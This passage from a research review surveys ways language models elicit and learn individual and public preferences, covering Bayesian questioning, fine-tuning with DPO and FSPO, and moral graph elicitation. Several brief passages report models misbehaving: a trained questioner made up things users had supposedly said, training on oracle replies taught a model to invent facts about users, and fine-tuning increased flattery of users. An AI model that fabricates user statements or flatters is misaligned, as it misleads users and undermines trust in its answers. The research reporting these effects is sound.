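They tested this on 20 Questions, a game in which the player identifies something by asking yes-or-no questions. BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the same model to ask good questions. GPT-4o's success rate on animals rose from 45% to 93%. Without the check against earlier answers, it fell to 25%. With the check but no calculation, GPT-4o chose among the candidate questions itself and reached 70%. GPT-4o could evidently write good questions but was less good at choosing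 the best one and keeping track of what earlier answers had ruled out.

BED-LLM's lead over plain prompting was smaller for preferences than in the game. With 200 simulated film fans and five multiple-choice questions each, its recommendations still got higher ratings, while the shortcut did no better than plain prompting. An animal either has feathers or doesn't, but a paragraph about someone's taste leaves many questions open, so even a well-chosen question yields less information. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questions and the simulated answers came from different families of models. This is encouraging for use with real people, whose answers won't match the interviewing model's expectations either.

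### How much other people's preferences reveal

Most people's preferences resemble someone else's, so a statistical model can use a few of a user's answers to predict their other preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes CAPE, a method that learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises its estimate of the probability that they want formal definitions and asks about that next. After five questions, it predicts the rest of the user's profile. GPT-4.1 then uses the profile to answer the user's question.

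The score runs from 0, for an answer written with no knowledge of the user, to 100, for one written with the user's full profile. CAPE, which has only about 12,000 parameters, averaged 80.8 over four sets of questions, including sets on medicine and mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. In one test with more talkative simulated users, the trained model made up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulator accepted them.

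But the average user's preferences, with no interview, score about 75.5, so the interview adds only around five points on this measure. Choosing the questions well adds even less, since five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. When the researchers removed the links between preferences, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions CAPE asked, which suggests that each answer is useful mainly for predicting the user's other preferences.

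In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) apply the same lesson to OPEN. They object that OPEN's features are chosen by a language model and may not be the ones that matter in the real decision. GUIDE helps investors choose a portfolio and builds its starting beliefs from a national survey of investors. A developer can inspect and edit the patterns it finds in the survey, for example that older investors tend to have shorter time horizons.

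GUIDE also depends less than OPEN on fixed features and comparisons. It can add a new dimension during the conversation, turn free text into evidence about the weights, and store strict rules such as "nothing above 40% risk", which no set of weights expresses well. It chooses each question, whatever its type, by expected information gain.

Tiwari and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated investors, 50 times each, with 75 portfolios to choose from. They also included PEBOL, a conversational recommendation method from *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024). PEBOL keeps a separate probability distribution for how well each item suits the user. The table gives the average regret, or how much worse the recommended portfolio was than the best one for that investor.

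| Method | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only, no survey data and no new dimensions | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE with all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Even the most basic version of GUIDE beat OPEN by a wide margin, although both asked only for comparisons. The main difference is that GUIDE's dimensions came from measured properties such as fees and volatility, while OPEN used ten yes-or-no features that a language model generated. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OPEN ran on GPT-5.4 mini and GUIDE on the larger Claude Opus 4.7. The simulated investors' hidden utilities were also simple weighted sums, the form GUIDE assumes.

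The extra question types barely helped in the first five turns and did harm later. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of a rarely used type looked informative but disturbed beliefs that were already accurate. Expected information gain is calculated from the model, so a high value can be misleading if the model is wrong.

### Whether newer models still need the help

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one might track its uncertainty without help. Early tests on smaller models were discouraging. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 did not improve as it received more information about what a user wanted.

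Training can improve this. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to imitate a statistical model that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe the approach for Google Research in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

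*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting models. Gemma 2 agreed with the statistical model's recommendation about a third of the time before training, no better than guessing, and 84% of the time after training to imitate that model. A copy trained on the users' actual choices reached 69%. This measure favours the imitator, since it was trained to agree with the statistical model. Still, the imitator's mistakes were also more sensible, as they leaned towards the statistical model's second choice. The users' actual choices may be worse training data because, in the early rounds, they depend on preferences that the user has not yet revealed in the conversation.

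Choosing questions seems harder to teach than learning from choices. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) also tries to train a language model to choose questions, so that the system doesn't have to calculate information gain during every conversation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained a language model on both the questions and the beliefs of a statistical agent, but found no comparable improvement on tasks left out of the training. Qiu and colleagues reported that learning from choices did carry over from flights to other recommendations and shopping.

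There is some evidence that larger models have caught up without special training. In the investment study, Tiwari and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini ask questions unaided. GUIDE reached its lowest regret faster for two of the five investors, the aggressive young one and the cautious retiree. Tiwari and colleagues describe it only as competitive for the other three. These results are much closer than those for OPEN and GPT-4, even though GUIDE is a stronger system than OPEN.

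However, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* reports that when leading models tried to discover users' preferences in the benchmark *PrefDisco* (2025), 29% of their attempts produced answers that suited the user less well than a generic reply. The stronger models in Choudhury and colleagues' study also did not clearly need less help. In the game with animals, BED-LLM added 55 points for the small Llama-3.1 8B and 48 for GPT-4o, but with everyday objects it added 16 for Llama and 30 for GPT-4o.

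The gap has probably narrowed, at least for short conversations in familiar domains, but these comparisons don't show that it has closed. They also used older models than Claude Opus 5.5, which Park and colleagues used to rebuild their agents. A statistical model still has other advantages, because developers can read its weights and computing a weighted sum takes almost no compute.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on people, but the later comparisons of questioning methods, including those with shopping tasks and investors, used simulated users. Researchers give each simulated user a fixed preference, so the statistical model always has one to estimate. The calculation of information gain assumes that users have settled weights from the start, but people who work out what they want while answering may not.

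## Third view: use gathered preferences to fine-tune models

Conditioning and weighted sums both leave the language model's parameters unchanged. A third group of researchers fine-tunes the model, for two reasons. Training can teach a model to ask better questions, and researchers can expand a person's few answers into a training set large enough to change how a model writes.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) argue in *STaR-GATE* for training the model that asks the questions. They argue that prompted models often ask questions that have little to do with the task, and that OPEN avoids this only by limiting itself to comparisons over a fixed list of features. Ordinary preference training may make this problem worse, because it rewards a model for answering well immediately. They cite earlier research that linked such training to fewer follow-up questions.

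### Rewarding the questions that helped

STaR-GATE combines GATE with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which a model trains on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reached the right answer. Preferences come with no answer key, so Andukuri and colleagues made one. They used three models:

- The questioner, Mistral 7B, sees a request such as "Can you recommend me a good book to read" and knows nothing about the person behind it.
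- The role-player, Mixtral 8x7B, sees a persona and answers questions as that person would. One persona is June, who owns a struggling bistro in Brooklyn and has a cat named Monet.
- The oracle, GPT-4, sees both the persona and the request, and writes an ideal reply without any conversation.

Training then runs in rounds:

1. The questioner holds ten conversations with the role-player about each request, asking one to three questions in each.
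2. The original, untrained questioner reads each conversation, and the program records how probable that model finds the oracle's reply.
3. The program keeps the conversation that made the oracle's reply most probable and discards the other nine.
4. The current questioner reads the winning conversation and writes its own reply to the request.
5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original questioner on the winning questions and on that reply. They leave out the role-player's answers, so that the model doesn't learn to talk like June.
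6. The new questioner goes back to the first step, with a different half of the training requests and personas.

In symbols, the questioner should maximise the average of

$$\ln p_0(g \mid t, s)$$

where $g$ is the oracle's reply, $t$ the request, $s$ the conversation and $p_0$ the probability under the untrained model. Since $p_0$ never changes, the questioner can raise the score only by having a more useful conversation. Suppose the oracle recommends a chef's memoir to June. A conversation in which she mentions her bistro makes that reply more probable than one in which the questioner asked whether she prefers paperbacks.

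The dataset has 25,500 combinations of persona, request and ideal reply, but only 110 personas, all written by GPT-4. Each half of the training set pairs 50 of these personas with 250 requests, and the test set pairs the remaining 10 with 50 new requests.

After two rounds, GPT-4 judged that the trained model's reply suited the persona better than the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Every user was simulated, and GPT-4 had also written the personas and the ideal replies.

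### Better questions or better replies?

In the fourth step, the questioner writes its own reply because a model trained only on questions loses the ability to answer. This step, which Andukuri and colleagues call regularisation, keeps the model's replies close to those of the previous round. When they left it out, the win rate fell with each round, as the model kept asking questions when it should have replied.

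Training on the oracle's replies instead didn't work either. The win rate dropped and then settled at 50%, no better than the untrained model. GPT-4 had written those replies with access to June's whole life story, so they could mention things that never came up in the conversation. A questioner trained on them learns to make up facts about the user.

Andukuri and colleagues also tested asking separately from answering. They gave the trained model's conversations to the untrained model and had it write the replies. The win rate reached only 57% after two rounds and was back to 50% after three. They attribute this to the untrained model never having learned to use such conversations. Much of the 72% therefore seems to come from the trained model's skill at using answers. For a service that passes Maya's record to a separate recommender, 57% may be the more relevant figure.

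The questioner also did somewhat worse with role-players it hadn't trained with, winning 65% of comparisons with Mistral 7B in that role and at most 62% with Google's Gemma 7B. But it may not need a stronger model to supply the answer key. When Llama 3 8B played all three parts, the win rate after one round was 65%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the oracle.

### Learning from the worst conversation too

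STaR-GATE never tells the questioner what a bad question looks like. Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, put some of the discarded conversations to use. They first fine-tune on the best conversations, much as STaR-GATE does. Then they generate new ones, pair the best with the worst for the same request and persona, and use DPO to make the first more likely and the second less so. The final replies get their own loss:

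$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,L_{\text{questions}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,L_{\text{reply}}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how much weight the reply gets. A value of 2 gives it two thirds of the weight. This was the best of the four values Dou and Liu compared, though they list 0.33 as the setting for their experiments.

TO-GATE won 83% of its comparisons with the untrained model, and STaR-GATE won 74% in the same test. The 9.32% gain reported in the abstract is in percentage points. Using DPO without the first stage gave only 61%, which Dou and Liu attribute to noise in the automatically generated conversations. Removing the contrast between good and bad questions reduced performance by 5.65 points, and removing the separate treatment of replies reduced it by 2.12.

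These users were also simulated, with GPT-4 as the judge, and its verdicts depended on the order of the replies. The model trained with DPO alone won 74% of the time when its reply came first and 49% when it came second. Dou and Liu ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. This removes the advantage of going first but doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge of the replies. They also found that late in training the questions kept improving by the oracle's measure, but the replies did not improve as much.

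Neither method teaches a model when it has asked enough. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) examines this with simulated users and requests from which the researchers had removed details. When models could choose how many questions to ask, training raised their score for recovering what the user wanted by 45 to 58 points. But they stopped too soon, getting answers to an average of 0.45 to 4.78 fewer questions than in a baseline that tied the number of questions to the number of missing details. Training with impatient users who might end the conversation early gave no clear advantage when the test users were impatient too.

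### From a few answers to thousands of labels

A developer can also fine-tune the downstream system. This training needs many labelled pairs of digests, but Maya's record is only a few lines of text. The developer can therefore have one model write the pairs and another, given Maya's record, predict which digest in each pair she would prefer.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes how such labelling works when it isn't tailored to a particular person. The labelling model reads a text and two candidate replies, and may reason about them first. The program then takes the model's probabilities of answering "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to one. If the model puts 0.60 on "1" and 0.15 on "2", the label gives the first reply a 0.80 probability of being better. With Maya's record added to the input, the model instead judges which reply she would prefer.

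*WildFeedback* (2024) builds preference pairs from real users' reactions to a chatbot's replies, without a separate labelling step. GPT-4 reads the reactions and summarises what each user seems to want, such as short and direct answers. In one version, the model in training then answers the same request twice, once with the summary in its instructions and once without. The reply written with the summary counts as the preferred one, and the users are not asked to compare the two.

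Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, produced more than a million labels in this general way, all for invented people. They showed the labelling model each pair in both orders and discarded the pairs where its choice changed with the order. Some personas also lacked the detail needed to settle a question. A persona with no mention of food might be labelled as preferring a vegan cake recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers had GPT-4o pick a side at random and write the choice into the persona, then relabelled that persona's pairs. The entropy of the labels dropped from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13.

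Filling a gap in Maya's record with an invented diet, which would be harmless for a fictional person, would add a preference she never expressed, and every later label would reflect it. A gap in a real person's record is a reason to ask them another question. Generating more labels adds no information about Maya beyond what her record contains, and anything else in those labels is the labelling model's guesswork.

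### From Maya's answer to a parameter update

Labelled pairs can train a reward model, or they can train the digest model directly through DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual goal of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference copy. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, the ideal model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

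Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for any two replies to one request, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$:

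$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose Maya tells the interviewing model that she wants short pieces to read between lessons, and her record then includes the line "prefers short pieces". The digest model writes two digests of the same morning's news, one of 80 words and one of 300. The labelling model reads the record and picks the shorter one, which becomes $y_w$.

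At the start of training, the digest model and its reference copy are identical. Both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. The update raises the log-probability of the short digest and lowers that of the long one, with a force of

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio for each digest. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the initial force is 0.05. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the short digest has gone up by 4 and that of the long one has gone down by 6. The loss is now 0.31 and the force has fallen to 0.027. Had the model moved just as far in the wrong direction, the force would be 0.073. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

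A rise of 4 spread over a digest of about 100 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) makes each token only about 4% more likely on average.

A single pair also doesn't establish which difference between the digests mattered. If the long digest happened to cover a celebrity wedding, the update discourages wedding stories as well as long digests, because the loss depends only on which digest won, not on why. Across many pairs with different stories, length becomes the one thing the winners share, which is the main reason to generate thousands of labels from one remark. If every subscriber gets digests from the same model, Maya's remark has the side effect of shortening everyone's.

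### Learning one person from a few comparisons

A neighbour of Maya's might want the long digest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A reward model trained on both gives the two replies nearly the same score and satisfies neither user. Its scores don't distinguish an even split from a case where nobody minds either way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a model can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, which is too strong, since a unanimous preference produces a large gap between the scores.

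Training a separate model for Maya would take far more comparisons than she will ever make. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) instead trains one model to adapt to anybody. Each training example contains a few choices by one person and a new pair that the same person has judged, and the model learns to predict the new judgement from the earlier choices. After training on many invented people, the model needs no further training for Maya. Her comparisons go into its input, so this is still conditioning, but training has changed the model's parameters to make better use of that input. Eight comparisons can distinguish at most 256 kinds of person, so the model must learn beforehand how people differ.

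On 1,500 simulated users, FSPO's replies beat those of the untrained model 82.6% of the time. Putting the same comparisons in the untrained model's prompt gave a win rate of 63.2%. FSPO's win rate rose to 90.3% when it wrote a description of the user before replying, but an untrained model given the user's actual persona reached 90.9%. Training mostly made up for the lack of a full description, which a good interview might supply directly.

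*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted sums like OPEN's, but its method, PReF, doesn't need a language model to name the features in advance. PReF starts from a large table with a row for each person, a column for each pair of replies, and the person's choice in each cell. It looks for a handful of features, and a set of weights for each person, that together reproduce the table. The features have no names, but GPT-4 suggested labels such as "informal versus formal" based on the replies that scored highest and lowest on each.

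For a new person, PReF only has to learn the weights. It asks the person about the pair of replies for which its prediction is least certain, and 15 answers chosen this way were more useful than 40 answers about random pairs. It then steers the language model towards high-scoring replies as the model writes, or picks the best of several candidates. PReF trains the scoring function and leaves the language model's parameters fixed.

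The table is hard to build because many people must judge the same replies. PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model fill in the missing judgements. On this partly synthetic data, PReF had a win rate of 80.2% over standard replies after ten answers, compared with 61.9% for prompts that the participants had written about themselves.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes something in between, a reward model with a small matrix $W$ that changes for each user. Each comparison updates it by

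$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,k_+^{\top} - \eta\, v\,k_-^{\top}$$

where $k_+$ and $k_-$ are vectors that represent the chosen and rejected replies, $v$ points in the direction of higher reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. When a new reply with vector $k$ arrives, that comparison contributes $\eta\,v\,(k_+ \cdot k - k_- \cdot k)$. A reply that resembles the one Maya chose moves towards a higher reward, and one that resembles the reply she turned down moves towards a lower one.

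Both FSPO and PReF have had trials with real people:

| Method | Win rate with simulated users | Win rate with real people |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO, against the untrained model | 82.6% (1,500 users) | 68.2% (50 people) |
| PReF, against standard replies | 83% after 10 answers, 85% after 20 | 67% after 15 answers (28 people) |

The rates were roughly 15 points lower when real people did the judging, although the questions were not identical. Still, it is encouraging that training on invented people carried over to real ones at all. PReF's result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

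Neither trial shows how much of the gain came from fitting the model to the individual user. A model can also win because preference training made it better for everyone. In Singh and colleagues' simulated test, a method related to DPO that used no examples from the user won 72.4% of the time, about two thirds of the way from an even 50% to FSPO's win rate. The human trial did not include such a comparison.

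### The same people, two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran that comparison with real users. It brought back 530 of PRISM's participants, from 52 countries, two years after the original ratings. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. All the models were based on Llama 3.1 8B, except for some of the prompted ones, which used the 70B version.

The first model was trained with ordinary DPO on all participants' pooled ratings. The second was trained on the same ratings, but with ten learned vectors for each participant placed before the prompt. Each participant's vectors are a mixture of components shared by all participants, so other people's ratings can help the model serve those who gave few. Part of the loss uses a generic set of vectors instead, which lets the model serve people who gave no ratings. The third model received a written description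 of the participant, and the fourth was the unmodified Llama.

| Model | Share of trials in which people liked its first reply best | Rating compared with unmodified Llama (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal vectors added 1.5 points, but when participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the rankings of the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original PRISM data.

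Short replies explain much of the poor showing of conditioning on written descriptions. Models given descriptions wrote the shortest replies, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would pick it. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the penalty in choices and rankings was no longer significant. Ratings also depended on what the descriptions contained. Descriptions with only demographic facts earned an average rating of 52, while those that included a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings earned 59, compared with 65 for personal fine-tuning. A newer or larger model would probably make better use of the descriptions than Llama 3.1 did.

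Length also explains part of the gain from fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned models wrote longer replies. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage of pooled training more than that of personal training, so fitting the individual may matter somewhat more than the raw gap of 1.5 points suggests. Fine-tuning also made the models flatter users more.

When PRISM participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. They also found it more acceptable for a system to learn from their explicit judgements and stated preferences (74 out of 100) than to infer what they want from things like chat history or demographics (53). An interview about one topic could provide more information for training a model on one person's preferences than the ratings and short statements PRISM gathered.

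### Training on both sides of a conflict

One person can hold preferences that pull in opposite directions. Maya may be cautious with her savings and adventurous in what she reads, and a model that averages the two will be lukewarm about both. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, train a model on both sides at once. Every scenario appears twice, once with the instruction to be, say, risk-averse ($p_-$) and a cautious answer, and once with the instruction to take risks ($p_+$) and a bold one. The loss adds the two:

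$$L = -\lambda_+ \ln \pi(y_+ \mid x, p_+) - \lambda_- \ln \pi(y_- \mid x, p_-)$$

Updating on the two sides in turn would make the outcome depend on which came first. Using the sum means that each update takes both into account.

GPT-4o wrote the scenarios for the main dataset, so the experiment contains no real users' preferences, although human annotators checked the labels on a sample of 200. After training on one side only, Llama 3.1 8B picked an option that fitted that side 94% of the time and one that fitted the opposite side 64% of the time. With paired training, the figures were 92% and 86%. Most of the gain on the opposite side comes from having both sides in the data, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same two-sided data reached 90% and 83%. On a second dataset, where the paired method achieved its headline accuracy of 96.67%, ordinary fine-tuning on both sides got the same score.

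In their abstract, Wang and colleagues also claim a 44.76% improvement in fitting individual users. In the results, that figure is the smallest model's accuracy when required to select every fitting option, up from 11.64% before training. The instruction in these tests also included the preference to follow. For a real user, the system would have to infer that preference from the record, which they attempt with three examples of the user's past behaviour.

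Conflicts can also make a question more informative. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) studies pairs of replies where two objectives favor different replies, as when one is more helpful and the other is safer. The paper's method chooses the comparisons from which the model should learn most. It picks many conflicting pairs without being told to, because no single model can match both objectives, so its prediction errors on those pairs stay large. The researchers compared the method with a version that used the same budget on pairs without conflicts, and concluded that conflicting pairs, which some methods treat as noise, can be useful training data. This analysis used scoring functions in place of people. An interviewer could apply the idea with Maya by asking whether she would still want the short digest if it left out the town council.

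## Fourth view: interview the public about how shared AI should behave

Maya can decide how long her own digest should be, but some decisions about a model affect everyone who uses it. For example, someone has to decide in advance what the news service's chatbot should consider when another reader asks whether she should have an abortion. At present, the developer's staff and the paid annotators who follow their instructions make most of these decisions. A fourth group of researchers wants the public to make them, and uses language models to interview far more people than human interviewers could reach.

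Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that it isn't enough for a model to do what each user wants, even if the user means no harm. They give the example of a model that helps a political party win votes. Competition may lead it to produce campaigns so persuasive that they damage everyone's ability to think about politics.

Another question is who has the standing to decide. In a survey of 51,993 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI develops, while 43% trusted independent experts.

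*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that voting works for any number of people but offers them only a few fixed options, while citizens' assemblies can discuss open questions but are hard to scale up. A model that interviews people and reads all the answers might be able to consult any number of people on open questions.

An earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, gathered public input without interviews. Constitutional AI is a form of AI feedback that uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, as its scoring criteria. Participants proposed principles on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, and Anthropic helped train a model on the resulting constitution. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*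 (2026) describes its performance as equal or even superior.

So a model can be trained on public input without getting worse. Klingefjord and colleagues object to the kind of input used. The public's principles included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for the second and mean opposite things by it, and neither principle helps a model answer a user who is considering an abortion.

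### From a slogan to a value card

Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, starts from a hard case. Participants chose one of three messages to a chatbot, from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a chatbot should consider in its reply.

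Klingefjord and colleagues use the interview to look for values in a narrow sense, which they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A value is a criterion that people use when they choose and that matters to them in its own right. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something they cherish.

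Klingefjord and colleagues use "attentional policies" to mean the things a person looks for when making a choice. They define a value as a set of these policies that matter in themselves and that people often use together. This definition divides broad words such as honesty into several values. One honest person looks for the limits of their evidence, another looks for ways a listener could misunderstand them, and a third checks whether their words feel true to who they are.

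People don't usually talk about their values like this, so GPT-4 had several ways to help. It could ask what they had paid attention to in similar choices, or what good a slogan or rule was meant to protect. If that failed, it asked about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. Once it had a list of criteria, it checked that the criteria weren't just means to an end. A second prompt turned the list into a value card with a title and a short summary, which the participant could edit. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants ended up with a card, even though some had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

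Two criteria from the abortion case show why the cards conflict less than the slogans. One is whether the chatbot can encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and the other is whether it can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. A single reply could do both. But a participant who believes that abortion is murder may accept the second card and still want the chatbot to discourage abortion, a demand the card no longer includes. Participants whose opening messages were more ideological were neither more nor less likely to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. That is reassuring about the interview, but it doesn't show whether they noticed what had been left out.

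### Voting on which value is wiser

A set of cards doesn't give a model a way to choose between them, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which values were wiser than others. They define value A as wiser than value B in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This may be because A clarifies what mattered about B, or because A balances B against something else that matters.

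Few people could apply that definition without help, so GPT-4 grouped cards that seemed to be better and worse versions of each other and wrote short stories in which an imaginary person moves from one card to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the program drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with a context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

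To find the leading values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. Apart from a change of scale, the score of a value $v$ is

$$s(v) = 1 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{L(u)}$$

where the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and 0.85 is PageRank's usual setting. Suppose three cards each have a single arrow, to "listen first", and "listen first" has a single arrow to "help her weigh her own options". Two other cards point to "give her the facts".

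| Value | Arrows received | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Listen first | 3 | 3.55 |
| Give her the facts | 2 | 2.70 |
| Help her weigh her own options | 1 | 4.02 |

A count of arrows would rank "listen first" highest. PageRank instead gives the top rank to the value that people judged wiser than "listen first", because it passes the support for "listen first" on to that value. Nobody compared that value with the three original cards, so the ranking makes sense only if wisdom carries over from one comparison to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues assume that it does and have some evidence for chains of one step.

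They hope this method will rank experienced people's values highly without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. These participants' most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of those conversations. As the program counted more arrows, this value climbed in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is the effect they were looking for, though I wouldn't put much weight on one value in one of three cases.

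### What 500 Americans made of it

The trial had 500 participants, who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and together they produced a graph with 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The graph contained only one small loop, in which the arrows led back to where they started. Klingefjord and colleagues left that loop out of the rankings because the method cannot resolve this kind of conflict.

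About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. Each participant also saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their card's position was fair. Around 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with similar samples, and moral graph elicitation got higher ratings on every relevant question.

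These ratings measure how people felt about an interview and a diagram, since the participants hadn't talked to a model that followed the graph. The arrows also depend partly on GPT-4, which wrote the stories and was instructed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing a second story for each pair, with the character moving in the opposite direction, and checking whether participants still prefer the same value.

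Participants were as likely to pick values from a different case (38.3% of the time) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are too broad to fit any one situation closely. The program had selected the displayed cards for their similarity to the participant's own, which would make cards from different cases harder to tell apart.

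### From the graph to a trained model

The 2024 paper leaves training to future work but describes two ways to do it. In the first, a program identifies the context of a conversation and looks up the highest-ranked value for it. People or a language model then rate possible replies by how well they follow that value's criteria, much as a model rates replies against a constitution. The program repeats the lookup at every turn, because a user who began by asking for advice may be in distress a few messages later. In the second, a model writes one reply for each value that applies, and the order of the values in the graph determines which replies are marked as preferred or rejected for a reward model.

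OpenAI funded the original work. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team described its goal as one model that Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures would all consider wise. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to switch to synthetic data for the next step, generating it according to the same theories of moral learning and fine-tuning an open model on it. The Meaning Alignment Institute also listed a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" among its projects.

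In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The institute used a chain of prompts to have a language model identify which considerations deserved attention in each of a set of harmful, heavy or exploratory questions, then write a reply that took them into account. It trained WiseLLama on these replies with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, and the model marks which value inspired each passage it writes. WiseLLama borrows the format of the value cards, but its training conversations came from a language model, so it can't show whether people would prefer a model trained on the 500 Americans' graph.

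### Eighty thousand interviews

The largest interviewing project so far belongs to a developer. Anthropic (2025), in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, described a version of Claude that interviews people for research. Kunal Handa, the lead author of the OPEN study, led the project. The tool works in three stages:

1. **Planning.** Researchers set the goals and hypotheses. Claude drafts the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edit the plan.
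2. **Interviewing.** Claude talks to each participant for 10 to 15 minutes. It covers the same main topics with everyone but adapts its follow-up questions to their answers.
3. **Analysis.** Claude reads the transcripts, answers the research questions and picks out quotations, together with a human researcher. A separate AI tool groups the answers into themes and counts them.

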